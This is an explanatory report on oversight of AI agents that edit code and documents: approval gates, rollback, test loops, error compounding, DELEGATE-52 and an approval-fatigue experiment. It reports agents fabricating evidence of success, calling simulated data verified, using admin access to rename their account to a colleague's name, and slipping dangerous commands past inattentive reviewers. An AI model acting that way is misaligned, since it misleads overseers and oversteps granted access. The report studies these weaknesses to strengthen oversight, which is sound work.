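# Human approval, rollback and automated tests as oversight of AI agents that edit code and documents

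## What are approval gates, rollback and test loops, and what should they prevent?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool, receives the result and chooses again. Agents write and repair code, edit documents and change databases, often making dozens of changes while the user does something else. Developers rely on three main designs to keep an agent's mistakes from doing damage. An *approval gate* is a point where the agent must stop until a person, or a second model acting as an *automated reviewer*, lets it continue. *Rollback* returns the work to a *checkpoint*, a state the system saved earlier. In a *test loop*, the agent makes a change, automated tests run, and any failures go back to the agent for repair. One product can have all three. According to *How Claude Code works*, by the AI company Anthropic, its coding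 agent Claude Code asks permission, saves copies of files and runs tests.

### Inside the agent loop

An agent's *artefact* is the thing it changes, such as a code repository, a contract or a spreadsheet. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the folder it is working in, and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, possibly after hundreds of calls. The main output is usually the edited files, and the final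 message may be a single line saying that the job is finished.

An agent's basic loop doesn't guarantee that the files are correct. The agent may well run tests or reread its edits, but an ordinary session ends when the model judges the task complete or needs more information, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*. Each new step starts from a text containing all the earlier steps, including any mistaken ones. When that text grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, which Anthropic warns may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

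Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to add refunds to its invoicing program, update the written refund policy to match, and run a database migration (a script that changes the structure of a database and often the records in it). She wants customers to have 30 days from the day they pay, but in her request she writes only "within 30 days". The agent reads the code, finds an issue date on every invoice, and drafts a plan that counts from that date. It then writes the refund function and tests that count from the same date. Its migration adds a "refundable until" column and fills it in for every existing invoice, and it rewrites the policy so that the 30 days start when the firm issues the invoice. All the tests pass, but the program, the database and the policy now contain the same mistake, and a customer who pays 31 days after the issue date can never claim a refund.

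### Over-reliance and propagated errors

An owner who accepts this work has over-relied on the agent. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of *over-reliance* as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. Accepting the wrong date meets the first part of the definition, and letting the agent work unsupervised on live customer records may well meet the second. The term describes behaviour rather than feeling, so someone who distrusts the agent but approves the wrong date because she is late for a meeting has still over-relied on it.

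The definition is a little harsh, since it also covers a reviewer who read every line carefully and missed a subtle fault. Ibrahim and colleagues instead sort reported AI incidents by whether people relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. That is closer to what most people would blame someone for. But cases are much easier to count under the outcome-based definition, because an experimenter can plant an error and record whether it got through.

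Psychologists knew about *automation bias* from older machines. It is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement even when better information is available. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice without checking it, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. People check less when a system seems highly reliable, and undue trust also grows as checking gets harder. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, attributes the central role to attention and reports the bias in both experts and novices. So although a more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, its overseer also looks less carefully for them.

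A *propagated error* is a mistake that grows or spreads because later steps build on it. In *LongDS-Bench*, a set of long data-analysis tasks for agents, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the term "cascade error" for a step that is reasonable in itself but wrong because it inherited an earlier error. The migration in the invoicing job fits this definition. It follows the refund function faithfully, so someone who compared only those two files would find nothing wrong. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) calls the earliest step that leads to the wrong final outcome the "root-cause error", which here is the choice of date in the plan.

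The outcome depends on which of these a reviewer finds. If the owner corrects only the odd sentence in the refund policy, the firm then promises customers something its program will not do, which is arguably worse than before. The two harms also reinforce each other. Once she has accepted the plan, every later step looks right to her because it agrees with what she approved.

### Where each design steps in

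Approval gates apply before something happens, and the person approving may have to judge a single action, a proposed plan, or a finished set of changes.

A *permission prompt* is a request for approval of a single action. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and each shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). When the agent wants to run the migration, the owner sees a request to do exactly what she asked for. She would find the faulty formula only by opening the script and thinking about dates. A permission prompt suits actions whose danger is clear from the request, such as a command that deletes the table of past payments.

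*Plan approval* happens before the agent carries out the work. Claude Code also has a mode for this, in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. If the plan contains the words "30 days from the invoice date", the owner can correct it in seconds, with no edits to undo. The plan may instead contain only "add a 30-day refund window", which is accurate but too vague for her to spot the mistake. The agent may also depart from the plan later.

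*Review of finished changes* happens before anyone merges the work into the main copy of the code, publishes it or sends it. The owner can now inspect the function, the tests, the script and the policy, but she has far more to read. If the agent has already run the migration on the live database, the review comes too late to protect the records.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, similarly divide oversight by time into control in advance (settings, standing instructions, lists of forbidden commands), planning together with the agent, monitoring while it runs, and review afterwards. Plan approval is part of planning together, as are splitting a task into small pieces and writing some of the code oneself. Permission prompts belong to more than one stage, since the user decides beforehand which actions require a prompt and answers the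 prompts during the run.

The reviewer at an approval gate can be a model rather than a person. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a classifier model checks most actions and blocks those it judges risky. Recent versions use this mode by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so many users now get automated review unless they choose human approval.

Test loops act after a change. Suppose the new refund code also breaks the sales tax calculation on ordinary invoices. This is a *regression*, something that worked before the change and no longer does. If the program already has a test for tax totals, the test fails, the error text goes into the agent's prompt, and the agent edits the code and runs the tests again. The owner may never hear about it. But the agent wrote the only tests that cover the refund date, and they contain the same misreading, so the wrong date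 is a *silent defect*, an error that passes the existing checks unnoticed. The policy document has no tests.

Rollback comes last, after someone has noticed a problem. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, and the user can rewind to an earlier state. Anthropic says these checkpoints cover only file changes, not actions on remote databases, other companies' services or deployed software. If the firm's database is remote, rewinding the invoicing job restores the old program and the old policy but leaves the new column in the database. If the program has meanwhile emailed customers about their refund deadlines, those emails are an *external effect*, a change outside the saved state that no checkpoint can undo.

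Rollback does not detect errors, but it can limit the harm from an error once another check or a customer complaint has revealed it.

### How to measure a check

A check's *catch rate* is the share of bad actions or defects it stops. This measure is nearly useless on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. It needs to be read alongside the *false-alarm rate*, the share of good actions the check stops. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, take both measures from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how well people tell a signal from noise. The theory distinguishes a reviewer's *sensitivity*, how well they tell errors from correct work, from their *response bias*, how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

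*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, has the standard formulas. With H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The value of c is negative for a reviewer who leans towards rejecting and positive for one who leans towards letting things pass.

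An invented example shows why both d′ and c are needed. An agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are bad. A nervous reviewer stops 9 of the 10 bad actions and 45 of the 90 good ones, so H is 0.9, F is 0.5, d′ is about 1.28 and c is about −0.64. A selective reviewer stops 7 of the bad actions and 9 of the good ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.81 and a c of about 0.38. The selective reviewer is better at telling good actions from bad, but lets three bad ones through, while the nervous reviewer lets through one. The firm should prefer the selective reviewer if a bad action means a typing error in the refund policy, but perhaps not if it means a wiped payments table. The best threshold depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do, which the formulas don't measure.

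The same arithmetic applies to an automated reviewer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, adds the "right-reason hit", where the reviewer rejects an error and also names the requirement that the work violated. The reason matters for an agent in a loop because the agent acts on it. If the reviewer blocks the migration because the script lacks comments, it stops the bad action once, but the agent will add comments and try again.

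Oversight also takes *human time*. A person must read and decide, then read again after each repair, and the agent sits idle while it waits for an answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an agent must pursue her own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. Repeated requests cause *approval fatigue*, a decline in her attention.

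The last factor is *recovery effort*, the work needed to put things right after a miss. If the owner catches the wrong refund date in the plan, fixing it means changing a few words. Once the work is finished, it means rewriting a function, adding new tests, recalculating a column and correcting a policy. After a month in use, the firm must also find the customers it wrongly turned away. Gates and tests are meant to reduce the number of misses, while rollback is meant to make each one easier to fix. A fair comparison has to count both, since a check with a mediocre catch rate may be adequate where mistakes are easy to reverse.

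### Seeing the error and reaching it

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns, about automated decision-making in general, that adding a human to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say that an effective overseer also needs four things. The first is *epistemic access*, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know what would avert it. The second is *causal power*, which is an available action that would change the outcome. The third is self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive to the task, and the fourth is intentions that fit the role. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include the first two in their account of intervention, which requires the understanding to recognise when action is necessary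 and the control to carry it out.

Sterz and colleagues wrote about people, but their conditions of knowledge and power also apply well to automated checks. A check helps only if the error shows up in what it examines and if it can still affect whatever the error changes. The tax test meets both conditions, because the wrong total makes it fail and the failure goes back to the agent, which can edit the code. File rollback can restore every file in the project but doesn't detect errors. The permission prompt can stop the migration before any database record has changed, but the owner sees little more than the name of a script.

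Reviewing the finished work can have the opposite weakness. By then she can read the formula, spot the wrong date and press "reject", but if the migration ran an hour ago, rejecting it leaves the deadlines in the live database unchanged. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to influence the system "pseudo-options".

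## How does one mistake spread through an agent's work?

In the invoicing job, one wrong date in the plan spread to the code, the database and the refund policy. This happens partly because a long job gives an agent many chances to make a mistake.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened at earlier steps, and never repairs an error. The probability that it gets all n steps right is then

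P = pⁿ

If mistakes at each step are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an 82% chance of finishing a 20-step job without a mistake. At 95% per step, that chance falls to about 36%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a job can get before the success rate drops to a chosen level s:

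H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has even odds of completing a job of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the job can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9%, about 693. The paper is optimistic about this, since a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a single step allows a much longer job.

The formula is a baseline rather than a forecast, because its assumptions don't hold for real agents, which can do better or worse than it predicts. One reason is that jobs differ in difficulty. An agent that never errs on half of its jobs and gets each step right with probability 0.90 on the other half still has an average accuracy of 0.95 per step, but it completes about 56% of its 20-step jobs without a mistake, because its errors are concentrated in the hard jobs.

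### When earlier errors make later ones more likely

One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes by turn 15.

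A running total is the simplest example of a mistake spreading, since one bad addition makes every later total wrong. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, by whether the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell as the conversation went on, so the models were making new mistakes as well as carrying old ones forward.

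To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models stayed close to perfect when the history had no errors, but did worse the more errors it contained. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of errors with another error.

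Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. This is encouraging for agents built on reasoning models, but it may not fully apply to coding agents, because they have to work with the files they wrote earlier, including any mistakes. A model adding numbers can continue from the last total without considering how it got there.

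### From the first error to the first symptom

Agents often repair their own errors, so the assumption that they never do is the least realistic one. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks scored by automated tests. They combined seven models from 2025 with three harnesses (the software that runs the agent loop). In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it.

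Repair changes the arithmetic a great deal. If the agent, or a check on it, repairs a share r of errors before anything builds on them, the effective accuracy per step becomes

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.95, and a check catches and corrects a share r = 0.8 of its errors before the next step, the per-step success rate p′ is 0.99. The chance of finishing 20 steps with no uncorrected errors then rises from 36% to 82%. Even a check that misses a fifth of errors can help a lot if it acts early enough.

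In the 1,184 failed runs, the repair usually didn't come early enough. A model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them against the full record. The labels marked the decisive error (the one that determined the eventual failure), the point of no return (after which the agent never recovered) and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the point of no return at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. Within a single run, the gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was often shorter than those medians suggest. The median gap was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten.

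"No return" is a judgement made in hindsight, and it means that the agent did not recover. A person who stepped in at that point might still have saved the job, but they would have had to notice that something was wrong. In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to record the finished work in the repository. Someone approving those steps one at a time would have seen a series of sensible commands.

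Mistaken beliefs of this kind were the most common cause of failure. Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of decisive errors to information the agent had but ignored, forgot or misread, and 33% to a lack of knowledge or skill. The largest group, at 31%, was actions based on an unverified assumption about the task or its surroundings. The invoice date error is of the same sort.

Error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one signal before the point of no return in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones. Some of that gap is expected, since a run where the agent responds well is likely to succeed. Still, it suggests that printing more error messages would not help much by itself.

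In 24% of failed runs, agents spent most of their remaining steps trying to fix something other than the real fault, typically for another 21 steps. In 26%, they fabricated evidence to support a claim of success, usually starting at or after the point of no return. An agent's confident closing message is therefore weak evidence that the job went well, particularly after a long struggle.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a separate model could do better. They gave it the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed the point of no return. Given only the task's name, this monitor caught 18% of the runs that had. Given the task's main requirements as well, it caught 29%. The gain was largest where the agent had ignored a stated requirement, with the catch rate rising from 3% to 22%. Most of the monitor's alarms were right, but it rarely raised one while the agent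 could still recover. Many errors don't look like errors to an observer who doesn't know what the user wanted. In the invoicing job, counting from the issue date looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that the owner meant the payment date.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

The record of a run sometimes contains what an observer would need. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026). Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at question-answering tasks. In the Who&When runs, the error that caused the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later.

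In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the contrary evidence in its input and did nothing about it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

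These numbers need some care because Anthropic's Claude produced the labels. A separate instance read each run and filled in a 38-field form covering where the error began, how it spread and whether anything contradicted it. No person labelled a sample of the runs for comparison, but Wang and colleagues could check one field against existing human labels, because Who&When marks the step at which each run made its decisive error. Claude placed the origin within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs, usually because the wrong assumption was already in the plan, and a later one in 11.

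That check supports the finding that errors start early, but it does little to confirm the 72% and the 88%. Both figures depend on Claude's view of what counts as contrary evidence, and an annotator who knows that a run failed may find such evidence more easily than someone watching it live. The sample also excludes successful runs, so the figures don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. In just over half of the 29 runs of one system, Magentic-One, a spreading mistake was not the only cause of failure, because the model provider's content filter stopped the run and the experiment's own script printed a final answer.

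An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, mostly a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the mistaken state. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem, so the same loop recurred in a different form.

### Why a faulty plan survives a restore

Restoring an earlier state may not be enough to stop an agent from acting on a bad belief. Wang and colleagues had Claude judge, for 95 runs, whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. Claude judged that it would have been in 35. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after a restore. In the remaining four, the error had contaminated state shared with other agents, which restoring one agent's state does not fix.

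In the invoicing job, suppose the owner discovers the wrong deadline and rewinds to the moment before the agent wrote the refund function. The plan is older than that checkpoint, so it comes back unchanged, and the agent writes the same function again. If she rewinds to before the plan, the agent has the same vague request and the same invoices, each with an issue date. Models vary somewhat from one run to the next, so it might choose the payment date this time, but nothing in the restored state makes that more likely, so the owner has to add the missing information herself.

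Restoring an earlier version works better when the agent had what it needed but slipped, such as by typing the wrong file name. Even in the 35 favourable cases, someone has to know how far back to go. Claude listed the controls that could have both observed the error and reached it. It included checkpoints in only one run and an independent judge reading the unused evidence in 70. These are opinions about recorded runs, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun any of them with the controls in place.

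Their sample also contains no external effects, so they illustrate that problem with a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up. It then sent its question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's state would clear its belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would keep its new name.

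Correcting the original mistake by hand has a similar weakness, because the correction must reach everything the mistake reached. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether language models can carry a changed fact through the rest of a scientific manuscript. If an author changes the number of participants in a study from 2,000 to 40, a sentence elsewhere that mentions its "large sample" must change too. On the hard cases, where the dependent statement is implicit or freely worded, the best system missed roughly 30% of the statements it should have revised.

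### DELEGATE-52: twenty edits to the same document

Documents can also deteriorate without any faulty plan. Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured how much of a document stays intact when a model edits it repeatedly with nobody checking in between, in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Microsoft Research, April 2026). Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles, recipes and Python code.

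Scoring edits normally requires an expert to prepare the right answer for each one. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that can be undone. Each task has one instruction to make the edit and another to reverse it. In the accounting example, the model first splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the ledger it started from, so any difference in content is damage.

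The researchers chained ten of these round trips together, for a total of 20 interactions. The starting documents are real ones found online, each 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The model also receives some related files it doesn't need, as it might in an office. Every interaction is a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, so self-conditioning on an old conversation can't explain the losses. Any damage carries forward through the document itself.

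For each domain, a program parses the document into its parts and compares them with those of the original. Ingredients make up 40% of a recipe's score, steps 40% and tips 20%. The score drops if 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams, but not if it is rewritten as 0.2 kilograms.

All 19 models lost content. These scores for six of them show how much of the original remained, as a percentage, and how many runs had at least one round trip that cost ten points or more:

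| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. A short trial would have predicted the final results poorly, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly tied after one round trip but 16 points apart by the end.

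The leading models lost less content than simple compounding would predict. If GPT 5.4 had kept 94.3% of the content on every round trip, it would have finished with about 56%, not 71.5%. One likely reason is that most documents come with fewer than ten different tasks, so the chain reuses some of them, and repeated edits do less harm. When Laban and colleagues ran a single task over and over, scores ended roughly 20 points higher than with a mixture of tasks. Ordinary office work is presumably closer to the mixture.

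Individual documents also degrade less smoothly than the averages suggest. For every model, large single losses account for at least 80% of the total damage. A typical document goes through several edits almost unchanged, then loses 10 to 30 points or more at once. A human supervisor may therefore relax after a few clean edits and miss the one that does the damage. How noticeable the damage is also depends on the model. Weaker models mostly delete content, which a reader might notice because the document shrinks. In the two Claude 4.6 models, deletion explains only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest is content that is still there but wrong.

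Python was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it retains at least 98% after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models met that standard for Python. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on prose, and better on local changes than on reorganising a whole document. So a developer who gets good results from an agent on code can't infer much about how well the same model will edit a contract.

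Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models scored about six points lower on average with the harness than without it, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. Such tools can let an agent change one line without disturbing the others, but the models mostly rewrote files by hand instead of writing programs to edit them. They also had two to five times as much text to read. The researchers say their harness was not an optimised agent system, so the result doesn't settle how a well-built commercial editor would perform.

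Results were worse with longer documents and longer jobs. In a separate test on five domains, GPT 5.4 retained 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 interactions, but only 60% of documents of about 10,000 tokens. When the researchers extended the chain to 100 interactions, the model's score fell below 60% and was still dropping.

### How far the scores carry over to real work

On 15 May 2026, Microsoft Research published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* to clarify the paper. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps, and reports a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models and an average loss of under 1% for Python. It also says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, which is plausible, but it gives no measurements of such systems.

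The round-trip method has limits. Few people ask for a ledger to be split and then merged again, and the final score can't show whether the forward or the reverse edit caused an error. A model could also score well by following only part of the forward instruction, because a smaller change is easier to reverse. Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to check for this and found that models had attempted only part of the task in about 17% of the steps sampled, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

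The scores also date from the spring of 2026. GPT 5.4 is from March of that year, and developers have released stronger models since. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on these newer models. They would probably do better, because OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 on the benchmark in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. But any estimate of how much of the 25% loss remains would be a guess.

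### Why a model used as judge misses much of the damage

Writing a separate parser for each of 52 kinds of document is a lot of work, so a developer might prefer to ask a second model whether the edited version still means the same thing. Laban and colleagues tested that shortcut on 9,851 reconstructed documents by comparing their own scores with those from general-purpose measures, including counts of changed characters, numerical comparisons of overall meaning, and ratings from GPT 5.4 as a judge.

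GPT 5.4 agreed best with the parsers, with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 means both ranked the documents in the same order. Many of the documents were easy to judge, however, because one that has lost half its length is obviously damaged. Among documents close to their original length, the correlation fell to 0.47, which corresponds to less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores. The other measures did worse.

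Some of the disagreement may arise because the parsers also overlook things. But the judges tended to give high marks to documents that contained serious mistakes and otherwise looked much like the original, such as a recipe with one changed quantity. An automated reviewer with the same bias would be most lenient towards the kind of damage that the best models now mostly cause.

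## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve each one?

A person who approves every action has a chance to stop each mistake before it does damage. In an experiment with more than a thousand paid testers, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while a model doing the same job stopped almost nine in ten. The company behind the experiment sells the model, which is a reason to check how the experiment was done, but surveys of developers also suggest that many people don't read permission prompts closely.

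### How an action reaches the user

When an agent requests a tool call, the software around the model determines whether to ask the user for approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users and their employers can write rules for this. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule prompts the user to approve it, and an allow rule lets it run. If no rule applies, the outcome depends on the session's *permission mode*. Manual mode prompts the user for most file edits, shell commands and network requests, but not for reading project files.

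A long job can produce hundreds of these prompts, so the product offers ways to reduce them. A user can click "don't ask again" on a prompt, or switch to a mode that accepts all file edits in the working folder, along with common file commands there, including deletion. The user can also start the session in bypass mode, which removes nearly all prompts, although Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment without internet access. For unattended jobs, a stricter mode blocks anything that would otherwise need a prompt.

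An allow rule can be as narrow as permitting only the command that runs a project's tests, but one that permits any Python command is almost unlimited, because a Python script can do things like delete a database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. The share with rules that allow any shell command was 5%, and another 43% had broad rules for Python and similar interpreters. It also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Many people who nominally approve each action therefore never see some of the riskiest ones.

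The prompts that remain can be hard to judge. Most commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and file systems and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but executes whatever the script contains.

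### The swapped-prompt experiment

Anthropic published its experiment in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default on most of its plans. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

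The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often only one of the two objected, which is enough to work out the full table:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
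| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both checks and let either one veto a command, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 800 more than the testers alone, but only six more than the automated reviewer alone, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points. Adding the testers to get those six would have required people to answer every prompt in every session.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewing model allowed. If they had been equally likely to refuse any of the commands, they would have caught about 16. Presumably some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the model. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first misses, but here the testers mostly caught commands that the model would have caught anyway.

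Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quick to approve from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to make the swap.

Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. On these figures, shorter sessions would help somewhat, but people would still catch far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer.

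### How far the result carries over

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome because it was justifying a change to its own product. The result depends heavily on which commands count as "clearly dangerous", and Anthropic had some freedom to decide that when testing its own reviewer. The Claude Code result would be more convincing if an outside group repeated it with commands it chose itself. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, was persuaded that automated review is better than constantly asking people, but he pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the harmful commands would still have gone through.

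The testers also weren't working in their own code. Someone whose company depends on a payments table has a reason to read a command that might delete it, while a paid tester in a disposable environment has little to lose and may just want to finish. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made the testers more careful, which would bias the result in the other direction. I can't give a better estimate, but 13.6% is probably too low for an experienced developer working on live records.

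Anthropic also left false alarms out of the published results for this experiment, which count the dangerous commands that each side stopped but not the safe ones. Without the number of false alarms, readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity (d′), or tell whether they failed to recognise danger or were just inclined to click "yes".

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required by the day's tasks and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately stopped 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required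 actions through. Those pooled rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a response bias (c) of about 0.66, so participants could tell overreach from required actions fairly well but leaned towards approving.

Several things probably helped Yan's participants do so much better than Anthropic's testers. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third involved overreach, so participants were often reminded that something might be wrong. However, some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures were quite reasonable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was away.

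People also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement). Anthropic avoided this problem by using clearly dangerous commands, but those should also be the easiest to catch.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on).

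Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for auto mode. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety system flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. The published percentages would then mean about six seriously harmful manual sessions and about seven automatic ones, so auto mode would be slightly worse. The system could flag more automatic sessions if, for example, it flags those in which the automated reviewer blocked something dangerous. Anthropic didn't publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

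Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for changes to important production systems, so people who stay with manual approval may be doing riskier work. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that a broad allow rule let through without a prompt, whereas auto mode suspends such rules. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode is no worse in practice, but it doesn't isolate the quality of human judgement.

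### What a 97% approval rate shows

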